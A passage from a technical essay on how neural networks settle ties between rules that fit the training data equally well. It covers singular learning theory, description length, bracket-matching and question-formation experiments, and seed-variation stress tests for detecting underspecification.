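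Equal-error ties violate a usual assumption of singular learning theory, that all the best-fitting weights make the same predictions on the training distribution. Lau and colleagues list this among their background assumptions as essential uniqueness. Agreement ties satisfy it when the two solutions are equally confident. For an equal-error tie, one can still apply the formula to each region separately, but the average losses Lₙ then differ by chance. The resulting fluctuation in the log odds grows with √n, while the complexity term grows only with log n.

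For the two 90%-accurate rules discussed earlier, the standard deviation after 10,000 examples is about 70, and a λ advantage of 2 contributes only 18. The posterior would therefore favour the more complex rule in about 40% of datasets, and after a million examples in about 48%. So in equal-error ties like this one, simplicity matters less as data accumulate, and sampling noise mostly determines which rule the posterior favours. If the intended rule is right on 51% of the examples where the two rules disagree, the same λ advantage raises the shortcut's chance of being favoured at 10,000 examples from 26% to about 36%.

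A rule's λ depends on how the network implements the rule and on the training distribution, since the distribution determines which changes to the weights raise the loss. Wang and Murfet measured different values for the same bracket models after changing the mix of training strings, without adding any that distinguish counting from nesting. The result that the odds grow as a power of n holds only while the distribution stays the same.

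The choice of loss causes a more basic problem. Developers routinely train classifiers with cross-entropy, which is minus the log probability of the label. If a network can classify every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and keeps lowering the loss, which approaches zero without reaching it. No finite setting w\* is then best, so the formula does not apply as it stands.

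Suppose a network has one weight, w, and gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−w)) on every example. After n examples, the likelihood is non-negligible only for weights above roughly log n. Under a standard normal prior, the probability of such a large weight falls roughly as exp(−(log n)²/2), faster than any power of n. The prior therefore affects the leading term of the free energy, whereas in Watanabe's formula it affects only the constant. If another rule reached the same probabilities with a weight half as large, its free energy would grow about a quarter as fast, and this advantage would eventually outweigh any fixed difference in λ.

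Label noise removes the difficulty by making the best weight finite. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, the best probability is 0.99 and the best weight is ln 99 ≈ 4.6. Assuming that both bracket rules give probability 0.99 to their verdicts has a similar effect. Limiting the weights to a bounded range guarantees a minimum, but on clean data it may lie on the edge of the range, and the standard argument requires it to be inside. Murfet and Troiani mix a small amount of random guessing into both the true labels and the model's probabilities, so that neither reaches zero. With clean labels and ordinary cross-entropy, the n² result is best read as an approximation that still needs checking.

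Even where λ is well defined, researchers usually have to estimate it. Lau and colleagues' estimator is

λ̂ = nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) over sampled weights − Lₙ(w\*)), with β = 1/log n.

If the volume V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, weights sampled with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)) have an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), so λ can be estimated from the losses of the samples. The sampler takes noisy gradient steps from w\*, and a penalty keeps it nearby.

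The estimates matched the known values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Theorists could work out those values exactly because these networks only multiply matrices together. Ordinary networks usually have no exact answer to compare with, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between similar models. Chen and colleagues sometimes got negative estimates for very degenerate solutions, which cannot be right, but the estimates still put the solutions in the correct order.

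Errors in λ matter because it is an exponent. With a million examples, an error of 0.5 in Δλ changes the predicted odds by a factor of 1,000. If two solutions have λ near 50 and each estimate is off by 5%, the errors can hide or reverse a true gap of 2.

All of this describes an exact posterior. Wang and Murfet hypothesise that gradient training also finds the solutions the posterior favours.

### When the shortcut is the simpler solution

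The solution with the lower λ gains posterior probability, but the formula doesn't determine whether that solution is the shortcut or the intended rule. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that it will often be the shortcut when designers want a model to follow human values, because those values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a heuristic that complies with them on most training inputs may need fewer effective parameters. This is plausible, but they do not measure λ for any such case.

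Description length gives a more concrete way to compare rules. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on the training inputs and takes fewer bits to describe. When such a shortcut exists, a learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with its data will never pick the intended one.

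In one of their examples, the intended rule accepts a string of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. The training inputs are all the strings of up to four symbols, and only `01` and `0011` are positive. Listing those two strings can take fewer bits than describing the general pattern, but the list rejects every longer positive string. In another, the positive cases are pairs of points on opposite sides of a single ring, and the negative cases are pairs on separate rings. The intended rule has to measure the distance around the ring. A simpler rule that only checks whether the points are connected gives the same answers in training, but it wrongly accepts connected points that are not opposite each other.

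The list in the first example would lose its advantage if training included longer strings. With strings of up to 100 symbols, the list would need 50 entries, while the general rule would stay the same length. This requires changing the training distribution, because drawing more of the same short strings doesn't change the length of either rule.

A preference for short descriptions amounts to a prior in which each extra bit halves a rule's probability. A shortcut that is 20 bits shorter than the intended rule starts with odds of about a million to one in its favor. Because these odds are between fixed rules, more data doesn't change them in an agreement tie. The advantage from a lower λ, by contrast, starts small and grows with more data. A network could have both biases, and they need not favor the same rule.

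The usual argument for preferring simple rules favors the shortcut if it is shorter than the intended rule. With n independent training examples, a rule of k bits that fits them all has an error rate of at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n on the training distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 100-bit rule that fits 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.7% at 95% confidence. A shorter shortcut gets a slightly lower bound than the intended rule. The bound is valid, but it covers only the training distribution, where the two rules agree.

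Yang and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, to evaluate arithmetic expressions step by step. In six versions of the task, they planted a signal in the written working that matched the final answer throughout training. In one version, the signal was an intermediate result that the model could copy. Models given the full working scored at least 99.7% on held-out examples of the same kind. When the signal no longer matched the answer, their accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and they gave the answer the signal indicated on 70% to 99% of examples.

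The models clearly learned to use the planted signals. There is weaker evidence that they did so because the signals allowed shorter rules, since Yang and colleagues did not measure the length of either rule as the trained networks implemented it. Copying a number certainly looks simpler than computing it. By the same informal standard, counting is simpler than nesting, because counting needs only one comparison at the end of the string, while nesting needs that comparison plus a check at every position.

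A shorter description does not guarantee a lower λ, however. Lau and colleagues construct a one-weight model that blends a simple function f₁ with a random lookup table f₂:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), with w between 0 and 1.

The model is the lookup table at w = 0 and the simple function at w = 1. Small changes in w barely affect the model near 0, because w⁸ stays tiny, but matter much more near 1. λ is 1/16 when the data come from the lookup table and 1/2 when they come from the simple function. So the lookup table is easier for this model to implement, even though it takes far more bits to describe. The two functions don't tie here, since each λ refers to different data. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived and suspect that in real networks the weights act more like a program's source code, which would bring λ closer to description length, though nobody has proved this.

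Murfet and Troiani study a case where the parameters are source code for Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers. They allow a small probability of misreading each instruction, which turns the discrete set of programs into a continuous space where every program has a coefficient λ. Two programs that compute the same function can have different coefficients, depending on how often a misread instruction changes the output.

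One of their programs checks whether a string contains the letter A. They ran it for two steps on six short inputs and looked at 30 possible single changes to its instructions. For 24 of the changes, a single misreading never altered the output. If only those 24 can vary, λ is at most 6, compared with 12 for a program in which all 24 mattered independently. A program that corrects its own errors can therefore have a low λ even if the correction makes it longer. This means the posterior could favor a longer, more robust implementation of the intended rule over a short but fragile shortcut.

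## How gradient training settles a tie in controlled experiments

Gradient training starts from one random setting of the weights, changes it in small steps that reduce the loss, and ends with a single network, whereas a Bayesian posterior spreads probability over every setting that fits the data. If two rules have the same loss, which one the network follows can depend on the initial weights, the order of the examples, the architecture, any penalty on large weights, and the optimizer's tendency to reach some equally good fits rather than others.

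*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* isolates the effect of random weights in a network simple enough to analyse exactly. The network computes

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx),

where W holds random first-layer weights that training never changes and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts only θ, and the correct output is a linear function of x. If the network has more units than there are training examples, many values of θ fit every example perfectly. Gradient descent from θ = 0 finds the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights.

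For a given W, the optimizer's preference determines the solution, so two runs on the same data can differ only through W. D'Amour and colleagues studied the limit in which the numbers of input dimensions, units and examples grow together. In that limit, two networks with independent random W have the same error on the training distribution, but their predictions differ almost as much as is possible for two functions with that error. For either network, adding a certain small shift to every test input roughly triples its error but barely affects the other network. Simulations with 80-dimensional inputs matched the theory.

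The threefold increase shows that each network has a weakness that the training data did not determine. An attacker would have to calculate that shift from the network's own weights, so the increase does not show how much harm an ordinary change in the data would do.

### Starting point, encoding and depth

A model with two weights can illustrate several of these influences. Suppose the intended feature x₁ and the shortcut feature x₂ both equal the label, +1 or −1, on every training example. A linear model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its squared error is (1 − w₁ − w₂)². Both weights have the same gradient, so training changes them equally and preserves the difference between them. From a start of (0.5, 0.1), training ends at (0.7, 0.3). When the features disagree, the model follows the one with the larger weight. This model therefore follows the intended feature, but one that started at (0.1,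 0.5) would follow the shortcut.

Now suppose the shortcut feature takes the values +2 and −2 instead. Training from zero ends at (0.2, 0.4), the perfect fit with the smallest norm. The shortcut feature contributes 0.8 to the output and the intended feature 0.2, so the model follows the shortcut, even though that feature carries the same information as before. With a small penalty on squared weights, training would end close to this solution from any starting weights.

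Depth changes how much the starting weights matter. With the original encoding, we can replace each weight wᵢ with a product uᵢvᵢ, as in a two-layer linear network. If uᵢ and vᵢ start out equal and positive, each product grows at a rate proportional to its size. Training then preserves the ratio between the products rather than the difference.

| Network | Effective weights at the start | Effective weights after training | Output when the features disagree |
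|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.5045 and 0.4955 | 0.009 |
| Two layers | 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.909 and 0.091 | 0.818 |

From the same tiny initial advantage, the one-layer model ends up almost undecided and the two-layer model clearly follows the first feature.

The loss also affects which rule a model learns. With the logistic loss, the weights of a linear model keep growing, so the starting point matters less and less unless the encoding treats the two features identically. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, considers a small imitation task with this loss and two tied rules. For linear models, there is a theorem that the encoding, not the initial weights, determines which rule the model learns. The question is open for nonlinear networks of finite width, even those with two hidden units, so the evidence for them is mostly experimental.

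### Counting, nesting and a third rule

Li and colleagues varied several of these factors in the bracket task. They trained transformers with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer, where each head combines information from different positions in the string. They set weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each of the 18 combinations, they used every pairing of five seeds for the initial weights and three for the data order, making 270 networks. The networks had between 53,000 and 153,000 weights, and each was trained for five passes through the 200,000 training strings. All reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings.

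Li and colleagues then tested each network on 1,000 strings like `))((`. A network that follows the nesting rule rejects them all and scores 100%, while a network that counts accepts them all and scores 0%. In the revised version of their paper, they grouped the networks by their answers to individual strings. One cluster counted and another mostly followed the nesting rule. A third accepted the strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest, so it scored about 55%.

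| Layers | Exactly 0% (counting) | First-symbol rule | At least 90% (close to nesting) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 72 |

Li and colleagues say the clusters support the view that networks either follow a rule or don't, with little in between. That describes the one-layer networks well but the deeper ones less well. Only three of the 270 networks rejected every test string. 53% settled on counting or nesting by a looser standard, which requires a network's score to reach 20% or lower, or 80% or higher, and stay there.

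The third cluster is odd because the first-symbol rule is wrong on about a quarter of the training data, so these networks can't have relied on it there. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit useful early in training remains in the networks, and that later learning suppresses it only on familiar strings. Most one-layer networks seemed to pass through a first-symbol stage, which supports this explanation, but the researchers could check individual answers at only five saved points in training.

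The networks in the third cluster may instead have learned to accept a string if the counts are equal *and* the first symbol is an opening bracket. This rule labels every training string correctly, so it ties with both counting and nesting, and it reproduces the cluster's answers on the test strings. Its second condition is the nesting condition o(j) ≥ c(j), checked only at the first position. A suppressed circuit would produce the same answers, so the answers alone can't establish which explanation is right.

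Depth had a large effect. None of the one-layer networks learned nesting, and two-layer networks tended towards it more than three-layer networks did. The number of heads made no significant difference.

Weight decay also affected which rule the networks favored, but the direction of the effect changed with depth. All 60 one-layer networks with weight decay counted, whereas 18 of the 30 without it ended up in the first-symbol cluster. At two layers, weight decay pushed networks towards nesting, and at the higher setting every network was closer to nesting than to counting. At three layers, it pushed them towards counting again.

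Even with all these settings fixed, changing only the random seed for the initial weights, or only the seed for the data order, often moved the test score by 10 points or more, and by over 90 points in the most extreme cases. Neither seed had a clearly larger effect.

Training time also mattered. Networks that learned counting generally did so sooner, while those that learned nesting often did so long after their held-out accuracy had levelled off. If the researchers had ended training at that plateau, they would probably have found fewer networks that had learned nesting.

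Li and colleagues tested how well depth, number of heads and weight decay predict the outcome by fitting a logistic regression on these settings to 150 networks and testing it on the other 120. Given one network from the nesting cluster and one from outside it, the regression ranked them correctly 95% of the time. When they left out every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay and tested on those, the figure fell to 54%, barely better than chance. Attention patterns were more useful in that test. The settings therefore strongly influence the rule, but in a way that is hard to extrapolate, partly because a regression of this kind assumes that weight decay always pushes in the same direction, which was not true here.

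The researchers also trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a string one symbol at a time. Every LSTM scored above 60%, so none learned to count. This suggests that recurrent networks favour nesting, as several earlier studies found. However, the LSTMs also had around 250,000 weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

### Forming English questions

Linguists have long studied a similar tie. To turn "My unicorn does move" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front. A learner could infer either a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or one that moves the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical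 "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules but all learn the correct one, so humans must have an innate bias towards rules based on sentence structure.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, used this task to study where such a bias might come from in neural networks. They removed from the training data every question that distinguishes the rules, then trained each of nine recurrent architectures from 100 random initialisations. The table gives the median share of test questions that began with the main auxiliary, so a high number means the networks mostly followed the correct rule.

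| Recurrent unit | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | did not learn the task | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

(GRUs and LSTMs have gates that control what the network remembers. Attention lets it look back at the input sentence while writing the question.)

Switching from attention by position to attention by content moved simple recurrent networks towards the correct rule and GRUs away from it. Neither design choice has any obvious connection to grammar. McCoy and colleagues traced part of the gap between GRUs and LSTMs to the fact that a GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1 and an LSTM does not. The lack of a limit may make it easier for an LSTM to count positions in a sentence. With attention by position, adding the limit to the LSTM raised its median from 0.05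 to 0.43, and removing it from the GRU lowered the median from 0.78 to 0.54.

Scores again varied with the random seed, ranging from 0.17 to 0.90 for simple recurrent networks with content-based attention. Only networks given the correct parse tree of each sentence favoured the structural rule on both this task and a second one about verb tense. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) later reported a clear preference for the correct rule in some networks that learned from plain sentences but had a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first.

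In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained 79 transformers on the same task, each with six layers and about 19 million weights. They used no weight decay, and essentially only the seeds differed between networks. All 79 had perfect held-out accuracy, but they split into two clusters, one that moved the first auxiliary and one that moved the main auxiliary.

Their training procedure came from Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), *Sometimes I am a Tree*, which studied how the training data affect which rule a network learns. The training set can include a second task, in which the network simply repeats a statement. Repeating a statement doesn't involve moving a verb, so these examples are consistent with both rules, but they still affected which one the networks learned. When none of the repeated statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" in the example above, the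 networks failed to learn the correct rule on all 50 random seeds. When all of the statements had one, the networks strongly favoured the correct rule. Accuracy on held-out data was 100% in every case.

So training data can influence which of the tied rules a network learns even when no example distinguishes between them. Qin and colleagues attribute this to training the networks to predict every word of the sequence. Because a clause in the middle of a sentence separates the subject from its verb, a network that tracks sentence structure can predict the next word more efficiently. Qin and colleagues also cite a finding from *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) that transformers learn the structural rule only when trained to model language in this way.

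When Qin and colleagues mixed the two kinds of statement, the results varied from seed to seed. Some runs settled on one of the rules and scored close to 100% or 0% on the separating questions. Others kept switching between the rules while their held-out accuracy stayed constant, so the rule they appeared to have learned depended on when training stopped. The scores split clearly into a high group and a low group only after the researchers excluded these unstable runs. Some of the intermediate scores in the bracket task may have a similar cause, since the deeper networks in that task also fluctuated more during training.

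### Which rule is the simplest?

Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on settings such as depth and weight decay. This qualifies a popular explanation for results like these, that training finds the simplest rule that fits the data. On paper, counting is the simpler of the two bracket rules. If it were simpler for every network, and weight decay favoured simpler rules, weight decay should have pushed the bracket networks towards counting at every depth. Instead, it pushed the two-layer networks towards nesting.

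Training may still prefer simple rules, but "simple" has to be relative to a particular network. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* instead writes each rule as a grammar and calculates the grammar's posterior probability, which balances its simplicity against how well it predicts the training sentences. That score changes with the training data, so it might account for effects like those of the repeated statements. But it is the same for a two-layer network as for a three-layer one, so it can't explain why they behave differently.

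A network-specific definition of simplicity can easily become circular. If the simplest rule is defined as whichever one the network learns, the claim that training finds the simplest rule is true by definition. Avoiding this requires measuring simplicity separately, for example by comparing the norms or the local learning coefficients (λ) of the two solutions at each depth, and then checking whether training finds the simpler one. Li and colleagues do not report such a comparison, so their results rule out a universal ranking but don't establish that nesting is simpler for two-layer networks.

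### Does gradient descent choose as a posterior would?

Singular learning theory defines simplicity relative to the network, but the theory describes a Bayesian posterior. Most networks learn by some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Wang and Murfet write that the link between SGD and the posterior "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem", though they found that retraining on reweighted bracket data shifted the networks' rules as the theory predicted.

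The best-known evidence for the link comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images, and repeated the training a million times from random initial weights. They stopped each run once the network classified every training image correctly, then recorded its labels for 100 held-out images. They treated networks that gave the same 100 labels as having learned the same function. To estimate the Bayesian probability of each function, they used a Gaussian process that approximates the behaviour of a very wide network with random weights. They conditioned it on the training data and drew a million samples.

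There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, but the same few dozen accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and Bayesian sampling. For these labelings, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 labelings that appeared under both methods covered 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues got similar results with other optimizers, with convolutional and recurrent networks, and with data on clothing and film reviews. They conclude that the architecture, rather than SGD, is the main reason why a network learns some labelings more often than others.

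*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) found that two variants of SGD reached individual Boolean functions about as often as randomly sampling weights that fit the training data would. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reported that posteriors based on random sampling captured the main trends in SGD-trained networks as data complexity and training set size varied.

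This is good evidence about how networks generalise within the training distribution, but much weaker evidence about how they settle ties. The 100 held-out images came from the same source as the training images. In the bracket task, this method would treat a perfect counting network and a perfect nesting network as the same function, because they would agree on every held-out string. The held-out set would have to include strings like `))((`, on which the two networks disagree, to test whether SGD settles the tie as a posterior would.

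The match may also be too imprecise to predict which of two tied rules a network will learn. A factor of ten is tiny compared with 30 orders of magnitude, but it can turn even odds between two tied rules into ten to one. Mingard and colleagues also found smaller differences that depended on the optimizer, batch size and learning rate, and these could determine which rule is learned in a tie.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, doubt that the correspondence is exact, calling the claim that training samples from the posterior "likely false" for real networks. Adding suitable noise to each gradient step would in principle produce samples from the posterior, but only after unrealistically long training. Ordinary SGD also does not distribute its solutions within a low-loss region as the posterior would. Scherlis and Belrose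 defend a weaker claim, that the chance of ending up in a region is proportional to the region's volume under the prior. This would be enough for a tie between counting and nesting, because only how often training reaches each region matters.

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) raises a stronger objection. In a model that can be solved exactly, SGD eventually confines the weights to a one-dimensional line, while the posterior gives some probability to every region of the weight space. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is therefore infinite. However, it compares distributions over weights, not rules, and even completely different distributions over weights could give the same odds for counting and nesting.

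A more relevant difference for ties is that gradient descent can get stuck. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that training without noise may remain in a local minimum forever, whereas a process that samples from the posterior will always escape eventually. The initial weights can therefore have a lasting effect on gradient training but not on the posterior. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) takes a middle position, arguing that with reasonable settings, SGD eventually behaves locally like a posterior modified to account for which weights SGD can reach.

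The Bayesian account could explain the variation between seeds in the bracket results if the posterior gave both rules a substantial probability, because independent samples from it would then vary too. But the posterior odds should rarely be close to even. If the rules' λ values differed by 2, the odds after 200,000 examples would be around 4 × 10¹⁰ to 1, and practically every seed would produce the same rule. For the odds to stay within ten to one, the λ values would have to differ by less than about 0.19, unless other terms happened to cancel the difference. Yet in five of the six combinations of depth and weight decay with more than one layer, some networks scored above 50% and others below.

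Either the two rules have nearly the same λ in all five cases, or the smaller terms matter a lot, or the starting point and data order influence training in ways the posterior does not capture. The last explanation seems most likely, but the calculation is rough because the formula for the odds is only approximate for clean labels and many of these networks followed neither rule exactly.

Levine lists the gap between the two theories as an open problem, summing it up as "Watanabe's theorem is Bayesian; gradient descent is not." The proposed starting point is a deep linear network, which multiplies several matrices together and whose training mathematicians can describe exactly. Under suitable initial conditions, a two-matrix network learns each independent pattern in the data according to the equation

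τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where s is the strength of the pattern, a is how much of it the network has learned, and τ sets the time scale. Learning is slow at first, then fast, and then levels off as a approaches s. With τ = 1 and a starting value of 0.001, the network has learned half of a pattern of strength 1 by time 3.5, but takes until 6.2 to learn half of a pattern of strength 0.5. When the patterns are far enough apart in time, the loss falls in steps, with a long plateau before each drop.

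Levine's "opposing staircases" conjecture is that a Bayesian measure of complexity rises a step each time the loss drops a step. Part of the problem is defining that measure. The usual one, λ, is defined at a minimum, but each plateau lies near a saddle point, where some nearby weights have a lower loss and the volume used to define λ does not shrink to zero. One candidate counts only the weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. A proof of the conjecture would connect gradient descent to singular learning theory in one solvable case. However, it would concern the order in which a network learns different patterns, and would not by itself give the odds between two rules that fit equally well.

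## Detecting a tie that validation accuracy hides

Since theory can't yet predict which of two tied rules a network will learn, developers have to test the networks they train. Validation accuracy, the score on held-out data from the training distribution, doesn't help because both rules get the same score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes a protocol that compares repeated runs of one pipeline:

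1. Train the same model several times, changing only the random seed.
2. Confirm that the runs score almost equally on held-out data.
3. Give every run the same stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to reveal which rule a model has learned.
4. Check how much the stress-test scores vary, whether they correlate with held-out accuracy, and whether the variation is systematic.

The second step guards against the possibility that some runs trained badly. The correlation matters because developers could pick a good model by validation alone if the runs with the best held-out accuracy also did best on the stress tests. Variation is systematic if runs differ consistently on particular kinds of input. For example, some of the bracket networks gave answers on strings like `))((` that all depended on the first symbol, although their accuracy of about 55% looked like guessing.

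Retraining requires the training data and the full training procedure, but no guess about which shortcut a model might learn. For a network trained from scratch, it may hardly matter which random choice changes between runs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Pairs of networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test images. Multiplying a single initial weight by 1.001 produced almost as much disagreement, 5.14%.

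For fine-tuned models, it matters whether the seed varies in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built 25 reward models, which score text by how much people are likely to prefer it. They used five pretraining runs, with five fine-tuning seeds for each. On new kinds of text, models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than models from the same run. Changing only the fine-tuning seed takes much less compute, but it understates how much the models could differ.

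### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test, which require different knowledge.

| Kind | What the tester does | What the tester needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Splits a test set by some feature and compares the scores of the groups | A feature that might matter, recorded for every example |
| Shifted | Scores the model on data that differ from the training distribution in a chosen way | An idea of which change might separate the rules, and correct labels for the new data |
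| Contrastive | Modifies individual inputs and checks how the output responds | How the output should respond to each modification |

A stratified test on held-out data can't reveal an agreement tie, because the two rules give the same answers in every group, but it can reveal a near tie. If one bracket string in 10,000 has equal counts but bad nesting, a held-out set of 100,000 contains about ten such strings. The counting rule gets all of them wrong, so its accuracy in that group is zero even though its overall accuracy barely changes.

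Testers can create a shifted test by transforming existing inputs, for example by blurring photographs, or by collecting new data differently. Ginjala and colleagues combined a shifted test with a stratified one by comparing demographic groups within Fair-Speech, a dataset separate from the audiobook recordings used in training. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, that rate varied by 4.68 percentage points across six seeds. The usual 95% interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

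A contrastive test for the bracket task could swap the two halves of `(())` to get `))((`. A network that follows the nesting rule changes its verdict, but one that only counts brackets does not. The study of skin lesions photographed with and without surgical ink used the same idea. A contrastive test doesn't always need correct labels, since a tester can know that ink should not affect a diagnosis without knowing the diagnosis.

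When the tester knows the candidate rules, the clearest test is an input on which each rule gives a different answer. Scimeca and colleagues used images whose colour pointed to one label, shape to another and size to a third. With three labels, a network that relies entirely on colour scores 100% if the tester counts colour as the correct answer, and 33% for shape or size.

This approach can miss a cue that the tester hasn't considered. Scimeca and colleagues also trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. The networks classified new photographs of the same kind perfectly, but when the three cues conflicted, none of them fully explained the networks' answers. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled, although a mixture of the three known cues might produce similar scores.

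### Fifty image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues applied the protocol to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They trained it 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points across runs. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was about 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large.

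Fifty runs are enough to estimate this variation fairly well. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval for the standard deviation on pixelated images is about 2.0 to 3.0 points. With six runs, as in the speech study, the interval would be about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, so small studies can detect variation but not measure it precisely.

The stress-test scores correlated only weakly with ordinary accuracy, so choosing the run with the best validation score would not reliably have selected the one that handled pixelation best. To check whether the differences were systematic, D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test, which shuffles the data repeatedly to find how often chance alone would produce a pattern as strong as the real one. Chance would do so about 1 time in 500 for ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings,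 and about 1 time in 5 for the ordinary ImageNet test images.

Part of the extra variation could arise because stress tests are harder. Ginjala and colleagues found that the standard deviation between seeds was 1.1% of the average error rate on easy audiobook recordings, 4.7% on harder ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. Difficulty therefore explains some of the increase, but the change in the kind of data seems to explain more.

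The ImageNet experiment is good evidence that the pipeline is underspecified. It does not show which rules the networks differ on, because pixelation obscures many features at once.

### Real differences and test-set noise

Seeds can also appear to differ because the test set is finite. Two networks with the same true accuracy will usually get slightly different scores on a set of 10,000 images, because they make mistakes on different borderline cases. On another 10,000 images, the lower-scoring one might score higher.

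Jordan separates this noise from real differences in accuracy. Let n be the number of test examples and pᵢ the share of runs that misclassify example i. If the runs' errors on different examples are independent, the variance of the test score is

(1/n²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

An image that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, adds nothing to this sum. Real differences between networks create extra variance, because a worse network makes more errors throughout the test set. Jordan therefore estimates the real variance as

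n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)],

and proves that this estimate is correct on average. "Real" here means the variance in accuracy that would remain with an unlimited test set from the same source.

For 60,000 fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, the observed standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.149 percentage points. Independent errors alone would produce 0.145, which leaves a real standard deviation of about 0.033. Jordan also split the test set in half. The best quarter of runs on one half averaged only 0.02 points higher than the other runs on the second half, so their lead was almost entirely luck.

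Jordan then fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early transformer language model, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning.

| Model | Observed standard deviation | Estimated real standard deviation | Real share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 7% |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 86% |

The differences between BERT-Base runs were mostly noise. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. The BERT-Large runs did differ in quality, which Jordan attributes to unstable training. This difference is not evidence of a tie, because it already appeared on data from the training distribution. A developer would have found it in the second step of the protocol, and could solve the problem by keeping a run that validates well.

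Ties should produce little real variation between runs on the training distribution and more elsewhere. Jordan found this pattern in 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. The real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 points on the ordinary test images, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a set of sketches. Runs that did well on sketches were no better than others on ObjectNet, so results on one stress test may be a poor predictor of results on another.

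Test-set noise can't explain the ResNet-50 results on pixelated images either. Since pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is at most 1/4, the noise with 50,000 images has a standard deviation of at most about 0.22 points, which would account for less than 1% of the variance D'Amour and colleagues observed.

Noise complicates the correlation check. Among Jordan's ResNet-18 networks, the observed standard deviation of accuracy on ordinary images was 0.118 points, but the real standard deviation was 0.034. Even if real accuracy fully determined stress-test performance, noise would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.29. The weak correlations for ResNet-50 therefore don't prove that real accuracy was irrelevant. But if the ResNet-50 networks were similar, a real difference of 0.034 points on ordinary images would have to become about 70 times as large on pixelated images to explain the results there, which seems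 unlikely. A developer choosing between runs has the same practical problem whatever the reason for the weak correlation.

Jordan's formula also can't detect an equal-error tie, because it measures differences in accuracy and the two rules are equally accurate. A tester would have to compare the runs' individual answers. Suppose half the runs follow rule f and half follow rule g. On any two images that f gets right and g gets wrong, the same half of the runs would get both right. If the errors were independent, only a quarter would. Jordan checked all 50 million or so pairs of CIFAR-10 test images, and only five differed from independence by more than 2 percentage points. So these networks almost certainly do not divide into large groups that follow clearly different rules on the training distribution, though they could still do so on images from outside that distribution.

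### When every run agrees

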